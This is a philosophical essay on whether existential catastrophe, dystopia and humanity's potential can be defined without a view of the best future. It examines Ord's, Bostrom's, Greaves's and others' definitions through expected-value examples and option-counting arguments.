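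Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a description can sometimes commit us to an evaluation. She claimed that anyone who agrees that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect can't consistently deny that it was rude. A common reply is to try the same argument with "lewd". Someone can agree that a dance was an overt sexual display and still see nothing wrong with it, so they have to admit at most that it was lewd in some neutral sense. If the argument fails for "lewd", it should fail for "rude" too.

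Arguments about dystopias have the same form. A believer can accept that their religion will govern a society for ever and still deny that this makes it a dystopia. By the reasoning about "lewd", the inference from "most people in this society are in constant agony" to "it is a dystopia" isn't automatic either. It seems undeniable only because nearly everyone already believes that agony is bad.

Many philosophers think an argument by John McDowell shows that a thick concept has no neutral equivalent at all. The argument rests on the claim, known as *shapelessness*, that the things a thick concept covers form no pattern we could see without grasping the evaluation. Beating a dog, mocking a stammer and refusing to speak to a lonely relative can all be cruel, but they look nothing like each other. Someone who had memorised a list of such acts without understanding what is bad about them wouldn't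 know how to continue it.

Ord's and Bostrom's examples are at least as varied. The electric-shock society has pain but no ruler, the police state has a ruler and prisoners, the religious world has neither pain nor prisoners, and the machine civilisation has no people. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the list's purpose has to decide whether to add a world in which everybody spends their lives in a delightful simulation. She would have to ask whether such lives were worth living, because she couldn't decide by looking for a resemblance to the other examples.

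However, this supports McDowell less than it seems to. Ord and Bostrom define their categories by the absence of value, and worthless things needn't have anything else in common. In Ord's sense, "dystopia" is almost a thin concept, and its descriptive and evaluative parts are easy to separate. The descriptive part is that a civilisation survives and can't escape its present form, and the evaluative part is that this form has little or no value. But the descriptive part alone also applies to a permanent paradise, so it isn't a usable definition of dystopia.

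McDowell's argument doesn't rule out a narrower concept, such as "a permanent society in which most people are in severe pain", because anyone can recognize such a society, including a sadist who likes it. But this concept covers only part of what Ord and Bostrom want to include.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

Bostrom's comparison with democracy suggests that only some cases of dystopia should require a moral judgement. A country might hold honest elections but deny the vote to prisoners and to foreigners who have lived there for decades. Whether it is fully democratic depends partly on who ought to have a say. People still use the word "democracy", and political scientists rank countries by how democratic they are.

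The comparison shows that a concept can be partly evaluative and still be useful, but it shows less about how we recognise a dystopia. Bostrom's jar of pebbles clearly isn't a democracy, because it has no citizens, and the Moon clearly isn't a dystopia for the same reason. But Bostrom relies on a value judgement for his clear example of a dystopia, the miserable population in the wrecked ecosystem, though hardly anybody would dispute that judgement.

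Another difference is that arguments about democracy are mostly about borderline cases. People who disagree about whether a democracy must let prisoners vote will still agree that Norway is a democracy and North Korea isn't. With dystopia, people can place the same world at opposite ends of the scale. Most people would see the prosperous world as a triumph, but a classical utilitarian may have to count it as a failure.

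Cremer and Kemp argue that we must define what is morally valuable before we can identify what is dystopian. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a minimum and then undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't make ourselves safe from dystopias before we decide which futures are dystopian.

Their claim is too strong if defining what is valuable means giving a general account of the good. People with very different moral views can recognise the electric-shock society as a dystopia without agreeing on what a good society would be like. Cremer and Kemp partly concede this. They accept that almost no one would like to live in some futures, such as a nuclear winter, and they suggest in a footnote that it may be easier to start by specifying the dystopias that most theories of value reject than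 by developing a shared idea of humanity's potential. They also ask researchers to distinguish risks that are threatening on a wide range of values from those that are threatening only on a particular view of our potential.

The electric-shock society and the police state belong in the first group, and the prosperous world in the second. Ord's plan could work for all three. We can try to prevent the first two now, and people in the prosperous world could hold their Long Reflection in comfort if they hadn't already made their way of life permanent. The plan is less likely to work for the religious world and the machine civilisation. Many believers would be glad to live in the religious world, and some people who care mainly about suffering would not mind the machine civilisation. But a society that has permanently settled on one faith will not reopen the question, and machines without consciousness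 may have no reason to discuss it. So anyone who wants to keep humanity out of these two futures until the Long Reflection is over has to oppose them before it begins.

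## Does measuring lost expected value require a view of the best future?

The permanently prosperous world is far worse than the best possible future but far better than life today. We could also compare it with the future humanity could have expected, averaged over everything that might have happened. Ord helped write a definition of this kind five years before *The Precipice*. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

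### Two dictatorships

Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrive at this definition through two stories about a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth. In the first, mass surveillance makes rebellion impossible, and the regime lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. They think the worst of the damage came with the takeover, because after that humanity was bound to die out eventually. Bostrom's definition supports their judgment here, since the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

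In the second story, humanity has a slight chance of escaping, and Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it isn't, the category leaves out exactly the sort of event that people want to prevent. If it is and humanity later escapes, a loss classified as permanent turns out to have been temporary.

Expected value handles this case easily. Suppose humanity's future was worth 80 on average before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and there is a 5 per cent chance of escaping and recovering the full 80. The takeover reduces the expected value to 0.05 × 80 = 4, a loss of 95 per cent. If the last hope of escape then disappears, the expected value falls from 4 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe. The second loss is only a nineteenth the size of the first, but it is all the value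 that was left. If humanity escapes instead, the expected value rises back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and suggest that the origin of life was one.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition still depends on values, since "value" here means whatever we care about and plays the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's definition. But they point out that Bostrom compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. Under their own definition, missing out on a wonderful future that was never likely to happen is not much of a loss.

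### Extinction as the yardstick

The fraction of expected value that a disaster destroys depends on where we start counting. Suppose humanity's future is worth 61, and some aliens we will never meet have a future worth 1,000. If a disaster on Earth causes a loss of 56, it destroys 92 per cent of the value of our future but only 5 per cent of the total. Greaves solves this by measuring from extinction. She defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. The aliens' 1,000 then cancels out, because it is there whether we survive or not.

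An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α(E[V] − E[V given extinction])

The left side is the fall in expected value that C would cause. The bracketed part is the fall that immediate extinction would cause, and α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests that α could be 90 per cent, but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept is vague too. She reads "given" causally, as what would follow if C happened, so discovering a secret dictatorship that is already permanent is not itself a catastrophe.

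This formula doesn't refer to the best possible future, but it does need numerical values for the futures it compares, so a ranking isn't enough. We have to know how much worse a permanent dictatorship is than a flourishing civilisation, and how much better it is than extinction.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses gambles to explain what such quantities mean. Eutopia, its word for a future close to the best achievable, is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. Likewise, if extinction is worth 0 and flourishing is worth 100, a dictatorship worth 5 is as good as a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of flourishing and a 95 per cent chance of extinction. People who rank these three outcomes in the same order could easily disagree about that gamble. Someone who thinks extinction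 would be better than the dictatorship will give the dictatorship a negative number.

### The same regime at three prices

Suppose humanity has a 60 per cent chance of flourishing, a 20 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Flourishing is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and α is 0.9. If the dictatorship is worth 5, the expected value of the future is 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 61. Extinction would reduce this to 0, so the benchmark is also 61. The dictatorship would reduce it to 5, a loss of 56 out of 61, or 92 per cent.

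| Value of the dictatorship | Benchmark | Loss when it begins | Share of the benchmark | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 12 | 17% | No |
| 5 | 61 | 56 | 92% | Yes |
| −50 | 50 | 100 | 200% | Yes |

At −50, the takeover is twice as bad as extinction would be, which is sensible for a future worse than no future. The cut-off is about 6. If α were 0.5, the cut-off would be about 33, and a dictatorship worth 20 would count as an existential catastrophe.

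All three rows could describe the same regime. Only the evaluator's opinion of it differs, so the definition is not neutral among contested values. But it does not seem to require a view of the best possible future, since the evaluator did not have to decide whether flourishing was the best humanity could do.

Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the odds beforehand. Suppose the dictatorship is worth 5 and already has a 75 per cent chance of happening, while flourishing has only a 5 per cent chance. The expected value is then 8.75, and the takeover loses 43 per cent of it, which is too little to count. The dictatorship is as bad as before, but there was less expected value to lose. If everyone knows that the dictatorship took over years ago, supposing that it happened changes nothing. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the probabilities from before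 it happened. She prefers the probabilities that an evaluator's evidence supports, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. On her version, two people with identical values but different evidence can disagree about what would be an existential catastrophe.

### When the future looks worse than extinction

Greaves assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, but pessimists and some animal advocates deny this. Someone who thinks even a flourishing humanity would do slightly more harm than good might value flourishing at −10, the dictatorship at −100 and extinction at 0. If she accepts the original odds, she would calculate the expected value of the future as 0.6 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−100) = −26.

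The benchmark is now −26 as well, and nine tenths of it is −23.4. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than −23.4, so every event counts unless it raises the expected value by at least 23.4. A sneeze that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, so it counts. Extinction raises the expected value by 26, so it doesn't count. Guaranteeing that humanity flourishes would raise the expected value from −26 to −10, an improvement of only 16, so the guarantee also counts as an existential catastrophe.

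The pessimist may accept the verdict on extinction, but she can't accept the other two. A simple repair is to drop the minus sign and count any event that makes the future worse by more than 23.4. The sneeze then no longer counts, while the dictatorship still does, with a loss of 74.

This repair doesn't help people who think that the good and bad futures roughly cancel out. If flourishing is again worth 100 and the dictatorship is worth −299, the expected value is 60 − 59.8 = 0.2. Extinction would then be hardly any loss, and the benchmark is tiny. An election that raised the chance of dictatorship from 20 to 21 per cent at the expense of flourishing would reduce the expected value by 3.99, about twenty times the benchmark. If the dictatorship were worth 5 instead, the loss from the same election would be less than 2 per cent of the benchmark.

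Someone in this position needs another benchmark, and the obvious choice is some good future. A loss of 3.99 is small compared with flourishing, which is worth 100. But then she has to decide which good future to use and how good it must be, which is the question the extinction benchmark was supposed to avoid.

### How the optimum returns

Even people who are sure that extinction would be terrible can't ignore the best futures altogether. The dictatorship worth 60 in the earlier example lost only 17 per cent and didn't count. Suppose one percentage point of probability moves from flourishing to a future worth 1,000,000, perhaps one full of minds whose lives are far better than ours. The expected value becomes 0.59 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 60 = 10,071.

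Suppose the world then adopts a permanent constitution that guarantees ordinary flourishing and removes all risk of dictatorship and extinction, but rules out the extraordinary future. A future worth 100 is now certain, but the expected value has fallen by 9,971, or 99 per cent, so adopting the constitution counts as an existential catastrophe. The dictatorship now counts as one too, because it also loses 99 per cent. The 40-point difference between freedom and dictatorship, which earlier determined whether the dictatorship counted, now has almost no effect.

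The value of the best future now affects the result because expected value is an average over possible futures, even though neither the definition nor anyone's opinion of flourishing has changed. In the same way, one billionaire can raise the average wealth of a village without making the other villagers any richer. The extraordinary future doesn't have to be as likely as 1 per cent. A chance of one in a thousand would be enough to make the constitution count as a catastrophe, and a chance of one in a million would be enough if that future were worth a billion.

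To measure lost expected value, an evaluator has to decide whether very good futures are probable enough, and good enough, to dominate the average. If she leaves them out, she assumes that they aren't. She doesn't have to know which future is best or what it would contain. In practice, then, the definition can't be fully independent of the best possible future, but it depends on that future less than a direct comparison would.

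How much value a future loses can depend enormously on whether we compare it with a near-best future or with expected value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* discusses a model in which the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between zero and one. The essay suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. The average future would then involve no loss of expected value, even though it would be a catastrophe compared with the near-best future.

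We could reduce the influence of unlikely futures by dropping the word "expected". Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The constitution would then be a catastrophe only if the extraordinary future would otherwise have come about, which had only a 1 per cent chance of happening. Many people will find this result more sensible.

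But under this definition nobody could be certain in advance which events were catastrophes, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may still fall. Trivial acts could also count as catastrophes. If you help someone across the road, you may change which children are later born, and one of them may establish a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it a little strange to call your help an existential catastrophe, although she doesn't think anything objectionable follows. She prefers the expected-value definition but regards both as reasonable.

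### Are futures all or nothing?

The exact numbers would matter less if every realistic future were either wonderful or nearly worthless. Bostrom suggested something like this in his reply to Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). Beckstead had objected that the enormous value of the future is a reason to care about anything that permanently alters the course of history, not only existential catastrophes. His examples include the rise of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution.

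Bostrom answered that the concept of existential risk already includes becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state. He added that the concept is more useful the more sharply the likely scenarios divide into very good and very bad ones. He wrote that extinction is "quite dichotomous" and that many sufficiently good civilisations might over time approach the best possible path. If the scenarios instead vary continuously, we need a more complicated calculation. He conceded that the importance of such complications depends partly on unsettled issues in axiology.

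*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against *Dichotomy*, the claim that the difference human-originating life makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high figure, and that nothing we do can move it to any other value. The paper's main target is Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

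They divide the value of an action into two parts. Its existential impact comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. In their example, a strong world government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but lowers the value of a future worth 100 by 5 per cent, so its existential impact is 1 and its trajectory impact is −5. Maxipok favours the government because it counts only existential impact. If Dichotomy were true, trajectory impact would always be small, and following Maxipok would rarely lead to the wrong choice.

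### The case for Dichotomy

One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that societies that become good enough might keep improving, so a civilisation able to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator might never care about what is good. They also consider an economic argument for convergence, which is that selfish wants are easily satisfied, so in a vastly richer world even a weak wish to do good would govern most spending. But some selfish wants, such as the desire to be richer than everyone else, have no limit. People who sincerely want to do good may also be wrong about what it is, and could, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

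A comment on *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of the essay, argues that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to pool their evidence and should converge on similar views. The argument doesn't apply to people with fixed causes, because sharing evidence won't reconcile someone who wants to help chickens with someone who wants to help cows.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that a narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. These are good reasons to think some futures will be close to the best. But Dichotomy also requires that hardly any futures fall in between, which would happen only if nearly everyone with power aimed at the same target and could reach it.

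Alternatively, value may have a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. Their intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. If the utopia is close to the ceiling, most decent futures may be close to it too. A ceiling this low would also solve the problem with the constitution, because if ordinary flourishing is worth 100 and nothing can be worth much more, no future can be worth a million and distort the average.

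However, the badness of a future seems to have no limit, even if its goodness does. Ten solar systems full of beings in agony seem many times worse than one. MacAskill and Assadi put the number of star systems within our reach at about 10^22. They argue that if the value of a good future stops growing at about the size of one solar system, a probability of more than one in 10^22 that somebody fills all of them with suffering makes the expected value of human survival negative. Greaves's benchmark would then be negative as well, and sneezes would again count as existential catastrophes. According to another comment on *Against Maxipok*, vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely as long as people can end their own lives, except when someone inflicts suffering to threaten others. But we would need to be almost certain of this for the benchmark to be positive.

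The remaining argument is that the best way to use matter and energy may be more than a thousand times better than nearly all other likely ways. A future devoted to any of those would then be almost worthless in comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, our senses usually respond logarithmically, so each doubling of a stimulus's strength adds only a fixed amount to the sensation.

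MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Anyone who prefers the certain option apparently doesn't believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. This preference is weak evidence, since we can't imagine the best possible experience and did not evolve to be as happy as possible, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

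### Mixed futures and mixed theories

Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, the future could still fall somewhere between worthless and the best possible, because different groups might settle different parts of space and use them differently. If a group that pursues the best use controls 30 per cent of the resources, the future has about 30 per cent of the possible value.

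A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that dividing space among a vast number of groups would make most futures about equally valuable. With two equal groups, each with an even chance of using its share well, the future will have 0, 50 or 100 per cent of its possible value. With a million such groups, it will almost certainly have between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent. Survival would then be nearly all that mattered, as Maxipok assumes. But this holds only if the groups choose independently. If the settlers all come from a few powerful states, their values will be related, and whichever state sends the most could make a large difference to the total.

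MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. If we give some credence to a theory on which futures are all or nothing and some to a theory on which they vary smoothly, our overall forecast includes many futures of intermediate value, unless the best futures are so much more valuable on the all-or-nothing theory that it dominates the calculation. But a theory on which the best use of resources is a hundred thousand times better than the rest would dominate even more, and a theory on which it is ten billion times better would dominate that one. Unless our credence in these theories falls quickly enough as the multiples grow, the expected value has no finite limit. Greaves's definition would then fail too, because nobody can work out 90 per cent of an infinite or undefined quantity.

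The most persuasive defence of Dichotomy relies on a weaker claim. According to a comment on *Against Maxipok*, it would be enough if most things that could permanently take us away from the best futures left us with less than 10 per cent of the value. They would then be existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would already mean trying to avoid them. The strong world government would be an exception, but Maxipok can allow exceptions because Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb.

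This weaker claim could well be true, but we can't test it with facts alone. Whether a permanent world religion leaves us with 5 per cent of the value or 80 per cent depends on what we think of the religion.

### Where the line falls

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and humanity's future is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. The expected value is 50. If α is 0.9, an event that commits humanity to a future worth less than 5 is an existential catastrophe, and if α is 0.5, the cut-off is 25. One future in five lies between the two cut-offs, so its classification depends on α, whose value Greaves admits is arbitrary. Small disagreements about value can also change the classification. If one person values a dull but peaceful world at 20 and another values it at 30, then with a cut-off of 25 only the first would call being committed to that world an existential catastrophe.

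Now suppose Dichotomy is true, with half the probability on futures worth between 0 and 2 and the other half on futures worth between 98 and 100. The expected value is still 50 and the cut-offs are still 5 and 25, but no futures fall between them, so both cut-offs classify every future the same way. At the cut-off of 25, a ten-point disagreement about any future's value would make no difference either. People could use the concept without agreeing exactly how good each future was, as long as they agreed which futures belonged at the top and which at the bottom.

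That agreement is not guaranteed. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* notes that on the total view, a small population with excellent lives would miss out on almost all value, while on some other views the opposite could be true. For example, one future might have ten billion people, each with a welfare of 100, and another might have a million billion people, each with a welfare of 1. On the total view, the larger population is a thousand times better, because its total welfare is 10^15 rather than 10^12. On a critical-level view, adding a person improves the world only if their welfare is above some threshold. If the threshold is 2, each person in the larger population makes the world worse, so that population is worse than extinction.

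If both futures were reasonably likely, a total utilitarian would call being confined to the smaller population an existential catastrophe, while a believer in critical levels would say the same about being confined to the larger one. Both could accept Dichotomy and still disagree about which future was the wonderful one.

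## Can potential be defined as keeping options open?

A total utilitarian and a believer in critical levels can't agree on which population would make the better future, but they could agree to postpone the decision. While both futures remain possible, each person could still get the one they prefer, so both have a reason to oppose anything that would permanently take the choice away. Perhaps an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's ability to choose its future. People could use this definition without knowing which future is best, so those with very different ideals might all accept it.

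### A set of possible futures

Ord comes close to defining potential as keeping options open. Maheshwari explains in *If Now Isn’t the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* that Ord identifies humanity's potential with the set of all futures that remain open to us. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord calls present-day humanity "pluripotent", a word biologists use for cells that can still develop into any tissue in the body. He says that if civilisation collapsed in a disaster that ruined the environment, and we could never rebuild, we would remain foragers for ever, with "very meager options".

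Ord deliberately doesn't say how this set determines the value of our potential. Our potential might be worth as much as the best future in the set or as much as the average one, and the two can differ enormously. People with different views of what is good can therefore use the same definition. Similarly, if a woman leaves her house to her first grandchild before any grandchild is born, her executor knows to insure the house against fire without knowing who will own it.

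Ord thinks humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom, so he wants us to become safe before we make any final decisions. The New York Review of Books describes his "grand strategy" as having three steps. The first is existential security, which requires escaping the present dangers and setting up institutions that will keep the risk low from then on. The second is the Long Reflection, a public conversation about what to do with our potential, which Ord thinks could last for centuries. The third, to be started only after the other two, is achieving that potential.

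Ord told Fitch that people might discuss, for example, how to govern a growing number of planets, and whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common or different groups should be free to change in different ways. They might choose a single future for everyone or many separate ones, perhaps with a constitution to stop the civilisations from fighting. Nobody would have to take part in the discussion. Ord accepts that wrong answers could still squander some of our potential, but humanity would already be safe and would not need to hurry.

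### The value of deciding later

Bostrom also argues for keeping our options open, because he thinks our present ideas about value may well be confused and we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He therefore sees great "option value" (the value of being able to choose later) in preserving and improving our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it.

Suppose humanity has to choose between two plans, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. If a century of debate would raise the chance of picking the better plan to 80 per cent, waiting is worth 80. If there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out during that century, waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, which is still better than choosing now. We can calculate this without knowing which plan is better. But the gain depends entirely on people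 choosing more wisely later. If the debate left them guessing, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 50 = 45.

For this reason, Bostrom wants more than survival. He hopes humanity will gain much better judgement, a greater ability to coordinate, and more technology and resources, without corrupting its values. Coordination and technology would give us more options, and better judgement would help us foresee what each involved. Anyone can check whether a civilisation has more technology, but deciding whether its values have become corrupt takes a moral judgement. If a religious people lost their faith during the Long Reflection, an atheist might say that their values had improved, while a believer would say that their values had been corrupted.

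The argument even gives some pessimists a reason to prevent extinction. Someone who suspects that an empty world would be better may be wrong. If people survive, they can still choose extinction later, but nobody can undo extinction. Bostrom says in a footnote that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, so that it could do so in the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favoured this. But a pessimist who expects people to reject extinction whatever the arguments will see little value in keeping that option open.

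Bostrom offers this as a complementary way of thinking about existential risk and keeps his existing definition. To turn this way of thinking into a definition, we would need a way to tell how much potential a set of futures contains.

### Three readings of potential

Greaves considers three ways to measure potential. The first is the value of the best future that remains possible. On this reading, an existential catastrophe would be an event that drastically reduces that value. Potential can fall but never rise, since an impossible future can't become possible later. She compares a lost future to the lifelong relationship that someone misses by not going to a party.

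This reading makes the best future part of the definition, and Greaves thinks it fails anyway, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. The person who stayed at home might meet the same partner somewhere else. Even after human extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back where it was. We could count only realistic possibilities, but a possibility is realistic only if it is probable enough, so the definition would have to include probabilities.

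Greaves's case *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch* raises the same difficulty without relying on exotic physics. It resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story of a world dictatorship that humanity has a slight chance of escaping, with the chance put at about 1 per cent. People who escaped might still reach the best possible future, so by the first measure the takeover has destroyed almost none of humanity's potential. Greaves thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe.

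On the second reading, potential is the expected value of the future. On the third, it is the expected value the future would have if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Ord mentions the first and third readings in an endnote.

To compare the three readings, suppose that flourishing is worth 100 and that extinction and life under the dictatorship are each worth 0. Before the takeover, humanity has a 60 per cent chance of flourishing, which would rise to 90 per cent if everyone acted as well as possible. If people overthrow the regime, humanity's prospects return to what they were before the takeover.

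| Meaning of "potential" | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best possible future | 100 | 100 | None |
| Expected value | 60 | 0.6 | 99% |
| Expected value if everyone acts as well as possible | 90 | 90 | None |

The last row shows no loss because "everyone" includes the dictator, and the best thing he could do is resign. Greaves rejects this reading, arguing that many existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, worry us precisely because we don't expect humanity to behave so well. The reading works better for losses that good behaviour can't repair, as when a war destroys a resource that people need to rebuild civilisation.

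One could ask instead how well the dictator's subjects could do while he stays as he is. There would then be a loss again, but someone would have to decide whose bad behaviour to take for granted. Maheshwari also doubts whether we can treat humanity as a single agent, because it has no procedure for deciding as a group.

Greaves concludes that, on the best reading, a definition based on potential is equivalent to one based on expected value, so it is no more neutral among contested values. To stay neutral, we would have to measure how many options humanity has without asking how good they are.

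### Counting options

Economists have tried to do this for individual people. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, whatever the chooser happens to prefer. They proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets that contain only one option offer the same amount of freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two different options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
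- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these harmless-looking axioms imply that the only way to measure freedom is to count options. Suppose one commuter can only walk to work and another can only cycle. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If a bus service opens for both, they remain equally free by the third axiom, so walking or taking the bus offers as much freedom as cycling or taking the bus. Repeating the argument shows that any two sets with the same number of options offer equal freedom. The second axiom ranks pairs above single options, and the third extends this to larger sets. Pattanaik and Xu found the rule naive and suspected that their axioms had left something out.

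To count humanity's possible futures in this way, we would first have to say what counts as one future. If a single leaf falling in a different place makes a different future, a free world and a dictatorship both have endlessly many. If we group similar futures together, the count depends on how we group them. A dictatorship closes off nearly every group if we sort futures by form of government, but perhaps none if we sort them by the colour of official uniforms. We prefer the first grouping because we think government matters more than uniforms, so the count is not value-free.

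The economist Amartya Sen objected that under Pattanaik and Xu's rule, a choice between three terrible things offers as much freedom as a choice between three excellent ones. He thought we can't judge how free people are without considering what they have reason to value. Maheshwari finds the same problem in Ord's account. The set of all possible futures includes some with genocide and mass suffering, so if extinction is bad because it destroys the whole set, it is bad partly because it prevents genocides. She suggests either including only good futures or speaking of humanity's "positive potential".

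Either change solves her problem by putting a value word back into the definition. Ord also uses one in *The Precipice*, where he writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Cremer and Kemp presume that Ord means only the morally valuable options when he talks of keeping options open.

Even among restrictions on things people value, some matter more than others. In 1979 the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Most Londoners didn't practise a religion, but traffic lights stopped most of them every day, so Albania might have restricted fewer actions. Taylor thought nobody would seriously call Albania the freer country, because worship matters far more to people than crossing a junction without stopping.

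Suppose the world dismantles its nuclear weapons and sets up inspections so thorough that nobody can ever build another. This rules out every future with a nuclear war, but also those in which nuclear deterrence keeps the peace or a nuclear explosion saves the Earth from an asteroid. If we measure potential only by counting the futures still open, abolition could be an enormous loss. Most supporters of abolition would reply that these options were not worth keeping, and a believer in deterrence would disagree. Counting futures could not settle their disagreement, because it is about how dangerous the weapons are and how much danger is acceptable.

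We therefore need value judgements to decide which options matter, but they can be fairly modest. Taylor didn't need a theory of the ideal society to see that a ban on religion is worse than a red light. So if a definition based on options requires us only to recognise that some losses are serious, it may not need a view of the best possible future, even though it isn't value-free.

### Whose ability to choose?

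It might help to define potential as humanity's ability to choose between futures, rather than as the number of futures open to it. But if that means the ability of whoever is in charge, a dictator taking over the world might increase it. The dictator could carry out plans that a divided humanity could not, such as ending all wars or settling the galaxy, and Bostrom lists the ability to coordinate as something that gives humanity more options.

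To count the takeover as a loss, we have to say that the ability to choose should belong to people in general. Most of us would agree, but this is a view about who ought to have power, and someone who believes in rule by priests or kings could reject it. Extinction doesn't raise this difficulty, because it leaves no one to choose.

Ord says that once we have brought humanity to safety, we will have time to think, in a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. A few powerful states might provide the safety and then set the terms of the discussion. Humanity as a whole would then have kept its options open, but most people would have little say in which one it took.

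### Identifying the threats first

Cremer and Kemp's objection that Ord's plan is circular applies to every threat to our potential, not only to dystopias. We can't tell whether we have reached existential security until the Long Reflection has settled what our potential is.

The best reply is that we can recognise some threats without knowing exactly what they threaten. The executor doesn't need to meet the grandchild to know that a fire would be bad for the inheritance. Cremer and Kemp partly concede this when they accept that an asteroid strike could rule out many plausibly good futures. The reply works better for some events than for others, as three people with very different hopes for humanity show.

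| Permanent event | Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible | Someone who wants an equal society on Earth | Someone who wants the whole world to follow one faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Great loss | Great loss | Great loss |
| A police state that persecutes all religion keeps most people in misery | Great loss | Great loss | Great loss |
| A treaty bans the settlement of space | Great loss | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
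| A constitution protects every religion equally | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Great loss |

All three people can work together against the first two events before any Long Reflection. The other two events also close off options permanently, but the three people disagree about whether those options were worth having. We could define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes most of what people value on nearly every moral view. This definition would be nearly neutral between contested values and would not require knowing the best possible future. But it would leave out the permanent stagnation of a comfortable society, which Bostrom's definition includes.

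Cremer and Kemp also object that we can't reduce the risks without choosing between values. They point out that even the COVID-19 pandemic, a far smaller crisis, set people with different ideas of a good society against each other. A transhumanist thinks slowing down technology endangers humanity's potential, while other people think speeding it up does. Bostrom has discussed monitoring the entire population to protect against technologies that would let individuals destroy civilisation, an idea that some people like and others find appalling. Ord similarly told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach and diminish our potential in a different way.

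But people can disagree about a remedy while agreeing about the danger. During the pandemic, people argued about whether to close schools, but nearly everyone thought deaths from the virus were bad. We can also prefer measures that are easy to reverse. A ban on a line of research that lapses after ten years unless governments renew it closes off far fewer options than a permanent ban.

This answers only part of the objection. If the research would have produced a cure, some patients will die during those ten years, and for them the delay is irreversible. Someone still has to weigh their lives against keeping humanity's options open. Similarly, if the executor has to sell the garden to pay for the insurance, it matters whether the grandchild would have liked a garden.

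Cremer and Kemp's remaining complaint is that Ord describes our potential mostly in technological terms, even though his definition leaves open what that potential is. According to The New York Review of Books, he imagines descendants who colonise entire galaxies and have experiences beyond our present understanding. He also treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp say he never explains why farming, cities or states would bring us closer to fulfilling our potential.

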